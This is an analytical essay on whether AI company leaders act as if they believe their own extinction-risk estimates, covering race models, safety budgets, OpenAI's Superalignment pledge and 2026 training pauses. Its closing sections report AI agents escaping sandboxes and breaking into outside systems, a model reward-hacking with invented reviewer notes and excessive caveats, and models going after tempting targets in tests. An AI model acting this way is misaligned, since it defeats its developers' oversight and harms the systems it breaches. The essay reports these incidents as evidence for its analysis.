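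If the hazard is below (1 − g) × (α − β), racing at full speed is an equilibrium and lasting joint restraint isn't. Between that value and (1 − g) × α, the firms may race or restrain themselves, depending on what each expects of the other. Above (1 − g) × α, racing at full speed isn't an equilibrium, because a leader gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival never does.

So the size of the danger can restrain firms, but it may have to be enormous. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a firm racing at full speed would double its profits every year if its rival stood still, and that safety research moves at half that speed. Racing then remains an equilibrium up to a constant hazard of about 30% a year, far above the annual hazard that Amodei's 25% would imply if it covered a decade or more. Fudenberg and Koh model firms that care only about their lost profits, but they point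 out that restraint would be easier if firms also cared about the harm to everyone else. An executive who races at those odds may believe in the danger, but he is acting as if he cares about little beyond his company's profits.

The two models also disagree about openness. Armstrong and his co-authors find that knowing a rival's capability makes the race more dangerous, while Fudenberg and Koh find that hidden progress makes restraint harder to sustain. When firms can respond to each other, secrecy can let a firm that sprints build a lead before its rival notices and sprints in return. A company that sincerely wants a joint slowdown therefore has a reason to let outside evaluators see what it is developing internally.

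*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. Above a certain market size, the firms race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. Racing would look irrational to an observer who considered each firm by itself.

Some experimental evidence suggests that competition matters more than attitudes to risk. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), 338 people played a race game in pairs. Each round, a player chose safe development, which moved them forward 1 step, or unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps and paid more but raised their own risk of a setback if they won or tied. The maximum risk was 10%, 60% or 90%. The researchers had predicted safer play at 90% than at 60%, but found no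 difference. Players' attitudes to risk, measured separately, didn't predict their choices either. Players were more likely to choose unsafe development when their opponent had just done so, and those who were behind tended to take more risks than those who were ahead.

Those last patterns come from exploratory analyses, which the researchers ran after their planned tests found nothing. The setback also hit only the player who had taken the risks, so the experiment doesn't show how people behave when one player's gamble can ruin everybody. It does suggest that a company may speed up because it has fallen behind, rather than because its leaders have become less worried.

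### Why worried people stay

In 2023, after hundreds of researchers and executives signed the extinction statement, many people wondered why the signatories didn't quit. Daniel Eth (2023) answered in a blog post, *Given Extinction Worries, Why Don't AI Researchers Quit?*, which gives seven reasons without defending or criticising them:

- Their own research isn't dangerous.
- AGI is inevitable and more likely to go well if they are involved.
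- AGI is far enough away that they can keep working for now.
- They are committed to science for its own sake.
- The benefits of AGI outweigh even a risk of extinction.
- AI will reduce other catastrophic risks by more than it adds.
- AGI is worth building even if it causes human extinction.

The head of a frontier company can't easily give some of these reasons, such as that his company's work is harmless. Amodei can't say that the danger is far off when he has warned of agents able to seize the internet within a year. A few people do believe that extinction would be acceptable. *Making Sense of the Death Race*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, quotes Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, asking whether it would be "so bad" if AIs killed everyone and took humanity's place. The remaining reasons are compatible with almost any p(doom), so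 giving one of them doesn't reveal a person's estimate.

Musk's explanation is a bleaker version of the claim that AGI is inevitable. In June 2025, in remarks quoted in the same supplement, he said he had been dragging his feet on AI and humanoid robots because he didn't want to make *Terminator* real. He said he then realised that it was happening with or without him, that he could be a spectator or a participant, and that "I'd rather be a participant." A month later, he predicted that AI would most likely be good, but added that he would like to be alive to see it even if it wasn't (Hetzner, 2025, *Elon Musk says even if AI ultimately proves bad for humanity*).

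In those remarks Musk doesn't claim that taking part lowers the risk. In terms of the formula above, he is saying that c and p are about equal, so his only reason to take part is his private gain, whether he puts the risk at 1% or 20%. This is a believable account of his motives, partly because it is so unflattering, but it is a poor justification. Someone who only wants to see what happens can watch without taking part, and Musk is one of the few people rich enough to change how fast it happens by joining in.

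A person can also carry on even when stopping would make the world safer. AI Impacts' *Incentives to create AI systems known to pose extinction risks* (2022) describes someone who must either deploy the largest model yet or try to call off the project. She thinks there is a 1% chance that this model is the dangerous one. She values humanity's future a lot, but less than ten times as much as her career, so removing a 1% risk to it is worth less to her than a tenth of her career. She therefore deploys if calling off the project would be worse for her than losing that tenth.

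If she stops, she alone bears the loss, while extinction would harm everyone, and most of that harm doesn't enter her calculation. This explains her choice well if she puts the risk of extinction at 1%. At 25%, it does so only if she values humanity's future, including her own survival, at less than four careers, which few people would admit to. AI Impacts adds that she has even less reason to stop if she expects others to deploy such systems anyway. An executive who cares about humanity and puts the risk at 10% or more needs that belief to justify continuing much more than one who puts it at 1%.

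### Selection of optimists

The people who run AI companies aren't a random sample of those who have thought about the risk. As an invented example, suppose equal numbers of qualified people put the risk at 1%, 10%, 25%, 50% and 90%, and that those with higher estimates are less willing to lead an AI company. Half of the 1% group would do it, as would 40% of the 10% group, 30% of the 25% group, 10% of the 50% group and 1% of the 90% group. The average estimate is then about 35% among everyone and about 14% among the willing. Nobody has lied or changed their mind, but an outsider who took the leaders' average as the informed view would be badly misled.

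Promotion could have the same effect inside a company, since a board is unlikely to choose a chief executive who wants to shut the product down. Resignations may add to it. In 2024 OpenAI disbanded its Superalignment team, which worked on keeping very capable AI safe, after its leaders Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike resigned. But some people who resign stay in the race. Sutskever went on to found another AI company, Safe Superintelligence.

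*Making Sense of the Death Race* argues that selection affected who founded AI companies from the start. Some people in 2015 thought that controlling a superintelligence might be very hard, and none of them founded OpenAI. According to the supplement, its authors spoke to many of the eventual leaders beforehand, and those who did start companies had found a way to convince themselves it would be all right. The argument relies on the authors' own experience and includes no count of who declined to start a company and why. High risk estimates also haven't kept everyone out. Shane Legg, who co-founded DeepMind, once put the chance of extinction within a year of roughly human-level AI at "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%".

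Selection probably distorts leaders' beliefs about what would happen if they stayed out of the industry even more. A founder who expects his rivals to be as careful as he is has less reason to compete with them. The industry should therefore contain many leaders who believe their participation makes the world safer, whether or not it does.

### Does "others would do it anyway" hold up?

A leader who compares a 25% risk if his company stays with a 27% risk if it quits is estimating the effect of quitting today, which differs from the effect of the company having existed at all. Suppose the risk would have been 22% without the company, that its entry made rivals hurry and raised the risk to 27%, and that its own care lowers it to 25%. Quitting now would add two points, so he is right to stay. But the company has still added three points overall, so he can't use its influence today to justify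 having founded it.

The models give some reason to worry that new entrants make a race more dangerous. When μ and e are both 1 and nobody knows any capabilities, a third team in the Armstrong model raises the risk from 50% to 67%. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that dividing the same resources among more firms leads them to put less into safety and more into speed. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that racing makes opponents more likely to race, and rejects the idea that each side does better by racing regardless of what the other does. Musk's career fits this pattern. He helped create OpenAI as a counterweight to Google, and according to Tan he then launched xAI to counter both. This doesn't prove that any particular company increased the risk, since one that entered late or shared its safety research widely might have lowered it. But a leader can't simply assume that his rivals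 would have moved just as fast without him.

Competition more clearly fails as an excuse for refusing steps that wouldn't put a company behind its rivals, such as supporting a rule that makes every company pause. A company that pauses alone is overtaken by rivals who still create the risk, whereas a rule that binds them all lowers the risk without letting anyone get ahead. An executive who believes his own double-digit estimate of the risk and builds only because others do should therefore want such a rule, while one who thinks the risk is 1% would usually rather not delay his profits.

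Suppose, using invented probabilities, that a believer would back a strict rule for all companies with probability 0.7 and a sceptic with probability 0.2. If we start with a 50% probability that an executive is a believer, his support for the rule raises it to 78% and his refusal lowers it to 27%. Now suppose that a believer would pause alone with probability 0.05 and a sceptic with probability 0.01. From the same 50%, pausing would raise the probability to 83%, but not pausing would lower it only to 49%. Critics who want to show that a leader doesn't believe his own warnings would therefore do better to look first at the binding rules he has opposed.

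Backing a rule is good evidence of an executive's concern only if the rule could pass and would hurt the company. Executives can safely praise a rule that has no chance, and some rules help large companies by burdening smaller ones. An executive who opposes a rule may honestly think it is badly written. National laws also don't bind foreign competitors, which is why executives so often mention China. *Making Sense of the Death Race* proposes a test for that excuse. Someone who sincerely feared both a Chinese victory and a race would at least raise the idea of a treaty. Since then, Anthropic has offered to slow down if its global peers do, and Fudenberg and Koh report that Altman, Hassabis and Musk soon voiced support for Amodei's call to slow frontier AI development. Those statements pass the test, but they required little sacrifice. Pressing for a specific agreement, or letting outsiders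 check that the company is keeping to one, would be better evidence.

Opposing a rule that slows every company suggests disbelief in the danger, but opposing a penalty that falls on one company may suggest the reverse. Tan shows that if only the company that deploys an unsafe AI has to pay, the danger no longer cancels out of its decision. A $10 billion penalty for a disaster (again an invented figure) has an expected cost of $100 million to a company that puts its own risk at 1%, and $2.5 billion to one that puts it at 25%. A company that cares mainly about profit therefore has more reason to fight the penalty if it believes its product is dangerous, and one that accepts the penalty may just be confident that its product is safe.

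Competition matters least in an executive's private life. Moving his own money or making plans for his family because he fears a catastrophe gives rivals no advantage, so he can't blame the race for what he does or fails to do there.

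## Safety's share of compute, money and staff

The safety share is the part of a company's compute, money or staff that goes to reducing catastrophic risk. It looks like a promising measure of how much an executive fears an AI catastrophe, since a chip that runs a safety experiment can't train the next product at the same time. But to interpret it, an outsider has to know roughly how much an executive with that fear would devote to safety and how much the company actually does, and neither is easy to find out.

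### What a worried society would spend

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, the Stanford economist Jones (2025) estimates how much is worth spending to reduce extinction risk from AI. He assumes that someone will develop advanced AI, whereas his earlier model of how much extinction risk is worth accepting and Growiec and Prettner's model are about whether to adopt it at all.

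American government agencies value a life at about $10 million when deciding whether a safety measure is worth its cost. At that value, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than a year's GDP per head (about $85,000). If the danger comes once in the next two decades, the country could justify spending about 5% of GDP a year over that period. Jones compares this with Covid-19, when Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3%. He grants that the analogy has many limits and that nobody thinks 4% was exactly right.

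The $100,000 is what it would be worth to remove the whole risk, and money may not be able to do that. In Jones's full model, the risk of extinction that remains after spending *x* is

δ(x) = (1 − φ) × δ₀ + φ × δ₀ × e^(−αx)

where δ₀ is the risk if nobody spends anything, φ is the fraction of it that spending could ever remove, and α is how quickly spending removes that fraction. (Jones also multiplies *x* by the size of the population, which he sets to 1.) His baseline is a 1% risk that arrives after ten years. Unlimited spending could remove half of it, and a single year's entire GDP would remove half of that half. The best policy is then to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for the ten years, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. The calculation gives no weight to future generations.

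| Change to the baseline | Best spending, share of GDP a year |
|---|---|
| None | 15.8% |
| Risk of 0.5% | 8.3% |
| Risk of 2% | 23.2% |
| Only 20% of the risk is removable | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP removes 20% of the removable risk | 7.2% |
| A year's GDP removes 80% of the removable risk | 12.5% |
| Risk of 10% | about 40% |
| Risk of 25% | about 48% |

The last two rows, which Jones did not calculate himself, come from putting odds like Musk's and Amodei's into his equation and treating a catastrophe as the death of everyone. A risk 25 times the baseline justifies only about three times the spending, because each extra dollar removes less risk than the one before and leaves people less to live on. Even if an executive set a budget purely for the public good, it would therefore be a poor guide to whether they put the risk at 10% or 25%.

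The best share for safety also depends on how well the spending works. It falls if research achieves little, but also if research works so well that a small amount is enough. So an executive with a small safety budget may think that the risk is tiny, that safety research is hopeless, or that the problem is easy.

Spending nothing is harder to reconcile with a high risk estimate. Jones ran ten million simulations with risks between 0% and 2% and widely varying research effectiveness. Optimal spending averaged 8.1% of GDP but was zero in a third of the simulations, mostly those that combined a low risk with ineffective research. At a 25% risk and otherwise baseline values, spending nothing is optimal under his equation only if spending a whole year's GDP would remove less than about 0.7% of the removable risk. Someone who believed the risk was 25% and still thought no spending was worthwhile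 would have to be extremely pessimistic about research.

### Why a company would spend less

These percentages are shares of a country's output, so they don't carry over to a company's budget. Five per cent of American GDP is about $1.4 trillion a year. Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026). A full year of spending at that rate, all of it on safety, would cover little more than 1% of the $1.4 trillion.

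A company also captures very little of the benefit of safety research. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it could spend $1 billion on research that lowers everyone's chance of dying by 0.01 percentage points. At $10 million a life, the research is worth $1,000 to each person, or $340 billion to the 340 million people in the United States. If the company has 5,000 employees and owners, the research is worth $5 million to them. A company run only for its insiders would therefore turn down a project whose benefits to the country are 340 times its cost. Economists call such effects on outsiders externalities. Jones thinks they are huge for AI companies, and asks whether the government should tax AI chips and use the revenue to fund safety research.

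A profit-seeking company can therefore be expected to give safety a small share of its resources, even if its leaders are worried. Leaders who say they are building AI for humanity's sake can use that excuse less easily, and Anthropic's leaders can't claim that the law forces them to put profit first. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its share sale, describes the company as a public benefit corporation. Its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people affected by the company's conduct, and its stated purpose of developing advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit.

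Executives could still point to competition. Moving chips to safety research slows a company down, as precautions do in the Armstrong model, so a leader who thinks the world is safer with his company in front has a reason to limit safety's share.

### OpenAI's 20% pledge

When OpenAI set up its Superalignment team in July 2023, it admitted that it had no way yet to control AI systems smarter than all humans combined. It promised the effort "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". In *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, Kahn (2024) investigated for Fortune what became of that commitment.

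Half a dozen people familiar with the team told Kahn that it never received anything close to that amount and had to rely on OpenAI's ordinary quarterly compute budget. When it asked for "flex" compute, the extra capacity researchers can request between budgets, senior managers routinely refused. The team published an experiment in which a weaker AI model controlled a stronger one, but one source said the lack of chips held back its more ambitious ideas. Jan Leike, who led the team with Ilya Sutskever, wrote after resigning in May 2024 that they had been "sailing against the wind" and had sometimes struggled for compute. OpenAI then disbanded the team of about 25 and moved its members to other jobs. The company did not respond to Kahn's questions.

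OpenAI told US senators in a letter that summer that it had always meant the 20% pledge to cover safety work across the whole company, not just one team, and that it still upheld the commitment. The original announcement gives this reading some support, because OpenAI called Superalignment its chief bet but expected many teams to contribute. But OpenAI had also promised the compute for the problem of controlling superintelligence, and work on making the current ChatGPT more polite would not obviously count.

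The size of the promise was also unclear. One of Kahn's sources said that managers never told the team whether it meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% in each, or 1% or 2% at first and most of it in the fourth year. In every version, the percentage applied to the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023, which was sure to become a small part of its total. As an example with an invented growth rate, suppose OpenAI used 100 units of compute in the first year and tripled its use each year after that. It would use 4,000 units over the four years. If the team received 5 of the original 100 units each year, its share would be 0.5% of that total. If it received 20 each year, its share would be 2%. OpenAI could then have met the terms of its promise while using at least 98% of its compute for other things. The four years end in July 2027, so if OpenAI had left most of the work to the last year,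 it would not yet have broken the promise.

An April 2026 New Yorker investigation of OpenAI put the team's actual share of compute at around 1% to 2%, on the company's oldest hardware, according to Tech Brew's summary. If that is a share of the compute secured by July 2023, the team received a tenth or less of the promised amount, and less than half of what the 5%-a-year version would have given it in its first year. If it is a share of OpenAI's growing total, the figure is less damning. But Kahn's sources compared the team's compute with the July 2023 figure and agreed that it fell far short.

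Tech Brew reports that OpenAI has closed most of its safety teams. It also reports that when The New Yorker asked to speak to researchers working on existential safety, a company representative replied, "That's not, like, a thing." Closing a team doesn't necessarily end its work. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who is critical of the company, told Fortune that some of the Superalignment staff who stayed had moved to teams where they could work on similar projects.

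OpenAI's leaders may have refused the compute because they thought the danger was small, or because they thought other safety work was more useful. They can't have refused because the team had no use for the chips, since it kept asking for them and had plans for them. After Leike resigned, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wrote that the company would put more emphasis on testing models under development than on theoretical ways to make future ones safe. Altman later told The New Yorker, as Tech Brew reports, that much of traditional AI safety doesn't suit his "vibes". He could hold that view and still think a catastrophe quite likely, but he would then need some other plan for preventing it.

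Office politics may explain part of the shortage. In November 2023 Sutskever voted with other board members to fire Altman, who soon returned. Five of Kahn's sources said the team's problems with compute grew worse after that, and some thought it had lost the only person with enough influence to argue for its share. Another source said the shortage had existed from the start. If that is right, OpenAI's leaders probably never planned to deliver as much compute as they had advertised, and the pledge is almost useless as evidence of what they believed. The refusals are better evidence, but they came from several managers, including the head of research, Bob McGrew, and the chief technology officer, Mira Murati, so outsiders can't use them to measure Altman's private p(doom).

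### Publications, staff and accounts

No frontier company has made a comparable promise about its whole compute budget, so outsiders have tried to estimate the safety share from what companies publish. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026), a blog post from January, covers 59 posts on OpenAI's research blog since 2016, 86 on Anthropic's since 2021 and 233 papers in Google DeepMind's index since 2023. The post used one of Google's Gemini models to estimate from each title the probability that the work was about safety, capabilities or something else. It counted a publication as safety research if the safety probability rounded up to one, and fitted a curve to each company's share over time.

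Anthropic's safety share fell steadily, while OpenAI's rose and DeepMind's rose slightly. The author concludes that Anthropic's reputation as the safety company comes mostly from its output around 2023, and that someone judging by current publications alone might rank it level with OpenAI.

A falling share doesn't necessarily mean less safety research. If a company publishes ten safety papers out of twenty one year and fifteen out of fifty in a later year, its safety output has grown by half while the safety share has dropped from 50% to 30%. The author suggests that this may have happened at Anthropic, whose product teams now have more to announce. The method also gives a short post the same weight as a year-long project, and a title may not reveal what a paper is for. DeepMind's index lists research papers, whereas the other two companies choose what to feature on a blog, so the levels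 of their safety shares aren't comparable. The author would rather rely on the safety grades that the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, gives the companies.

Staff numbers are harder to find, and the best-known count is old. *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) reports an estimate that Kokotajlo, a former employee, gave Fortune in August 2024: OpenAI had employed about 30 people on AGI safety, and only about 16 remained. A company spokesperson replied that OpenAI was proud of its record of providing "the most capable and safest AI systems". Kokotajlo described the departures as people "individually giving up" rather than as dismissals. The departures are therefore evidence of what the researchers thought of OpenAI, while Altman's own choice was whether to replace them.

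Headcount is also becoming a worse measure of research, because AI now does much of the work. According to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* (2026), Claude models wrote 90% of the contributions to Anthropic's code in September 2026, and the average engineer contributed 45 times as much code a day as in 2024. Code isn't the same as research, and more of it isn't always better, but a dozen safety researchers with plenty of compute may now achieve more than fifty could without it.

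Financial accounts would show safety's share of spending if they listed it separately. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the industry, used press reports to break down Anthropic's 2025 costs of about $9.7 billion. It attributes $4.1 billion to computing for research and development, $2.7 billion to running models for customers, and $2.9 billion to staff and other expenses. Safety spending isn't listed separately. It must be somewhere in the research computing and salaries, but an outsider can't tell whether it makes up 2% or 20% of them. Epoch AI calls its Anthropic estimates "somewhat speculative" because they rely on second-hand reports.

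Anthropic's prospectus replaced many such estimates with official figures. Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) reports that by November 2026 the company had disclosed $900.9 billion in purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, with $70.7 billion due in the year to September 2027. Another $150 billion to $175 billion may follow under agreements with no fixed sum, according to The National Law Review's *Anthropic’s S-1* (2026). These totals don't distinguish chips that train and run Claude from chips that safety researchers use. A company can also decide how to divide the chips after signing the contracts, so even a sincere leader might not know safety's eventual share.

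Anthropic tells investors that it tries to reduce catastrophic risks, and the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026) quotes its warning that "there can be no assurance that our efforts will be successful". In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026), a blogger who writes about AI risk, argues that the company is playing down both the danger and its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety because it wants to sound like a normal business. If he is right, Anthropic has reason to understate its precautions to investors, who may dislike the expense, and to overstate them to the public and prospective employees, who may welcome them. A spending figure checked by outsiders would be more useful than the company's descriptions to either group.

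Mint reports that Anthropic issued about 847 million shares to a public benefit subsidiary, which will hold just under 5% of the company after the share sale. At the $74 a share Mint uses, they are worth about $63 billion, nearly twice Anthropic's revenue for the first nine months of 2026. But Anthropic owns the subsidiary outright, and the subsidiary could spend them on public benefits other than protection from AI. Once it starts to spend the shares, what it spends them on will be evidence of what Anthropic's executives believe about AI risk.

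### What the money would buy

Even a published safety budget would depend on what the company chose to count as safety. Researchers who train a model to refuse requests for bioweapon recipes are clearly doing safety work. Those who train it to follow instructions accurately may be making it safer or merely more useful, and engineers who protect its servers from hackers do work that companies outside AI also need. Counting all three groups could produce a safety share many times larger than counting only the first, and either figure could be reported honestly.

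Some costly precautions would not appear in such a budget. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by Mowshowitz, describes an exchange in October 2026 in which Amodei answered criticism from Nathan Calvin, an advocate of AI regulation. In his defence, Amodei cited choices including strict filters against biological misuse and a refusal to sell to companies based in China. The filters annoy some legitimate customers and the refusal gives up revenue, but neither involves much spending. Calvin's reasons for doubt included the company's huge compute deals and its internal spending on speeding up AI research. Mowshowitz accepts that Amodei's choices were expensive, but thinks other considerations forced several of them. Forgone sales may be better evidence of Amodei's beliefs than a budget line, provided the company didn't expect to win more business elsewhere by giving them up.

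Much safety work helps to sell products. Goldman points out that researchers concerned with future AGI developed some of the most effective ways of controlling today's language models, such as stopping them from writing malware or racist abuse. Businesses don't want to buy a model that does those things. An executive who dismissed the risk of extinction would fund that research anyway, so funding it is weak evidence that he believes in the danger.

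Research on controlling systems that don't exist yet has a less certain commercial return than safety work that improves the current product. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 95% of believers and 90% of sceptics would fund the product work, while 50% of believers and 10% of sceptics would generously fund the long-range research. If we start at 50%, learning that an executive funds the product work raises the probability that he is a believer only to 51%. Learning that he generously funds the long-range research raises it to 83%, and learning that he doesn't lowers it to 36%. Superalignment was doing long-range research, so its treatment is more informative than the overall size of OpenAI's safety budget would be.

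A sincere executive might still limit safety funding if he doubted that researchers could use more money well. That doubt was reasonable in 2023, when few people had the necessary skills and nobody knew which approach would work. It is less convincing now. Anthropic had $131 billion on hand when it filed its prospectus, by Mowshowitz's reading. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that extra computing turned a second-quarter operating profit of $974 million into a third-quarter loss. A company that can obtain $5 billion of computing at short notice has enough cash and chips to give its safety researchers more.

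Good researchers may remain scarce, but AI systems can increasingly help make up for the shortage. By Anthropic's own measure, Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI development work, a figure Calvin cited against the company. If Claude can do that much to make models more capable, Anthropic can presumably also use it to make them safer. The obstacle may be that capability gains are easy to measure, while nobody can be sure that a method for controlling a superhuman system works until such a system exists. An executive who believes this has an honest reason to keep the safety budget small, but also a reason to delay building the system.

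## Testing before launch, delays and pauses

A company that holds back a model loses sales and gives its rivals time to catch up. Executives who fear what they are building should be more willing than others to accept these losses by testing each model thoroughly and delaying any that behaves badly. OpenAI cut its testing times between 2023 and 2025. In 2026 it halted parts of its training twice and scrapped a launch, while Anthropic and Meta also held back models or training.

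### Shorter tests, 2023 to 2025

OpenAI allowed six months of safety testing for GPT-4, which came out in 2023. By April 2025, some testers were getting less than a week with a new model, according to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*, summarising a Financial Times investigation. More generally, testing time fell from months to days, according to Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025). *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025) notes that the Financial Times cited eight people familiar with the matter. Some researchers also said that OpenAI no longer checked rigorously whether its models could help someone make a biological weapon.

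OpenAI had already rushed the testing of GPT-4o in May 2024. That launch was its first big chance to apply its frontier safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, according to a Washington Post investigation reprinted in the Sun Journal. Testers squeezed the framework's evaluations into one week, although employees complained. The company had sent out invitations to the launch party before its safety team ran the tests, according to Windows Central's *OpenAI reportedly sent RSVPs for GPT-4o's launch party even before testing began*. A spokesman admitted that the launch was stressful for the team but denied that OpenAI had cut corners. But a member of the preparedness team told the Post that this was "just not the best way to do it", according to Washington Examiner's *OpenAI crunched safety testing in one week*.

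The single week covers only part of the testing, however. More than 100 outside red teamers, people who try to provoke harmful behaviour from a model, worked on GPT-4o between early March and late June, according to OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), the company's public account of the model's risks and tests. Some of that work therefore came after the launch. OpenAI published the card on 8 August, nearly three months after people began using the model.

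All this is weak evidence about how much Altman feared a catastrophe, because OpenAI's own employees expected GPT-4o to pass. Suppose one executive puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 25% but thinks nearly all the danger comes from models that don't exist yet, and gives the present model a one-in-a-million chance of causing it. Another executive thinks one in a million is the whole risk. If an extra month of testing would halve the present model's risk, it removes one chance in two million for either of them, and both may decide to launch. (The numbers are invented.)

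That excuse has limits, because nobody can be sure a new model is harmless before it is tested. A company that expects to build a deadly model one day also needs staff who have practised detecting one. The party invitations suggest that OpenAI's managers treated the test results as a formality.

The excuse also weakens as models improve. On 2 September 2026 Altman told Axios (2026) that OpenAI had "much, much, much more capable models coming soon" and that the next generation would be "sobering for everybody". OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra the next day. A leader may well fear later models more than the one he is about to sell, but OpenAI had already concluded before the release that Astra could find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected computer systems without a person guiding each step.

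### Tests in 2026

OpenAI had also changed what it tested for and when. In July 2026 some of its agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks with software tools, broke into the AI start-up Hugging Face during a test of their hacking skills. They first escaped from a sandbox, a closed-off computing environment meant to keep them away from real systems. Because this happened during a test, more testing before launch could not have prevented it.

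According to Astra's system card, OpenAI now requires Astra and similar models to undergo an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model behaves as its developers intend, before its own staff can use them. A bad result can block that use. In one test, which OpenAI ran itself in a simulation, the company gave models hacking tasks that were extremely hard or impossible and left tempting targets in the surrounding systems. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, went after those targets in 56% of runs and Astra in none.

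OpenAI released Astra just under four weeks after warning that the model might be critically dangerous. That is far longer than the week of testing for GPT-4o, but the two periods aren't directly comparable because OpenAI had been testing Astra before the warning.

Longer tests don't always find more. After Claude models broke into real systems during testing, Anthropic admitted that its pre-release auditing had not revealed misalignment that severe. An executive who had allowed six months for the same audits might have learned nothing more.

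### What the companies stopped

Most of the stoppages in 2026 affected reinforcement learning (RL), a stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and software rewards it for good results. Each task comes in an environment, which includes the tools the model may use and the program that scores it. Models sometimes learn to fool the scoring program instead of doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking.

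Anthropic lost time to reward hacking months before any public incident. In February it discarded three days of training on Claude Mythos Preview because the model had begun to game its rewards, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). The model was writing notes to a reviewer nobody had mentioned and adding excessive caveats to earn a reward for honesty. In April Anthropic froze all changes to its environments for about a month because it was producing environments faster than it could check them, and it found problems in more than 10% of those in use. That spring it also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work and paused most new product features.

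No scandal had forced Anthropic to do any of this, so a wish for good publicity is a poor explanation. But fixing a model that fakes its results also makes the model easier to sell. Anthropic's account comes from a post at the end of August, when the company had its own break-ins to explain.

The company gave up sales as well. On 7 April it announced that only selected partners could use Mythos Preview, because the model was so good at finding security flaws that the software industry needed time to prepare. The model had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. In the blog post *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, independent developer Willison (2026) accepted the company's reasoning. According to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, Anthropic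 had never before published a model card without selling the model. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* explains that the company later developed its Fable models, which have extra safeguards, to offer similar capabilities more widely. Calling a product too dangerous to sell is good advertising, but actually refusing to sell it costs money. However, the danger Anthropic described was hacking, which can ruin many businesses without threatening humanity.

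OpenAI's largest stoppage began after the Hugging Face break-in. The company immediately stopped running its frontier models in research systems where they could execute code or use tools with internet access. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that it then paused RL for two weeks on models it meant to release. The company also put its largest planned RL run on hold and held back work on Astra that fell short of new security requirements. On 18 August, Forkast reports, Mia Glaese, who leads alignment at OpenAI, said "We are very far from everything running back to normal". OpenAI restarted its largest run on 28 August and released Astra on 3 September.

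OpenAI said the new security work had brought "great cost and delays" but gave no total. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports outside experts' estimate that investigating the break-in probably used $4 million to $15 million of computing. ThePrint's *Sam Altman says OpenAI is slowing down* (2026) reports that OpenAI expected to spend $50 billion on compute in 2026. At that rate, even $15 million is less than three hours of spending. Postponing Astra probably cost much more. If the model would add 10% to OpenAI's revenue of roughly $40 billion a year, a four-week delay costs about $300 million, or less than 1% of a year's revenue.

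OpenAI also took on the continuing expense of having other AI systems watch its most capable models for signs of unauthorised behaviour. It estimates that this adds about 20% to the computing needed to run those models. A company that only wanted to look responsible could have paused for two weeks and then gone back to its old methods. But the monitoring may still pay for itself by preventing another expensive break-in.

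Anthropic's summer pause was less public. On 30 July it disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real systems in three incidents, after someone misconfigured an outside company's test environment. It stopped outside hacking tests of unreleased models. For several weeks it also stopped training them in its riskier RL environments while it built software to detect escape attempts. Most RL was running again by 31 August, though some high-risk environments remained closed.

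On 14 August, Anthropic said it would not need to pause its most capable models as long as it followed its safeguards, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). It was probably already holding back some of its riskier training at the time. If it had done so for publicity, it would have announced the pause, especially with OpenAI about to win praise for announcing one.

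Meta's delay lasted longer than most of these pauses. Chief executive Mark Zuckerberg disclosed in September that the company had delayed launching Muse, a personal AI agent, for several months to work on safety and security, as Infobae's *Zuckerberg cree que cada empresa tiene "la responsabilidad para avanzar al ritmo* (2026) reports. He argued that people won't use agents that don't do what they ask, and that companies face serious legal and financial consequences if their models cause harm, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). A leader with no fear of extinction would have both of these reasons too.

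OpenAI paused training again in September. It announced the pause on the 25th, hours after disclosing that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on federal websites, according to the Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed U.S. government sites* (2026). According to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, OpenAI later gave a different trigger, a research model that had used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began. The pause therefore began on 20 September, five days before the announcement, so headlines about federal websites are unlikely to have prompted it. During the pause, OpenAI set teams of agents to attack its defences. The agents escaped sandboxes and reached the live internet through previously unknown flaws,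 and OpenAI says it then fixed the weaknesses.

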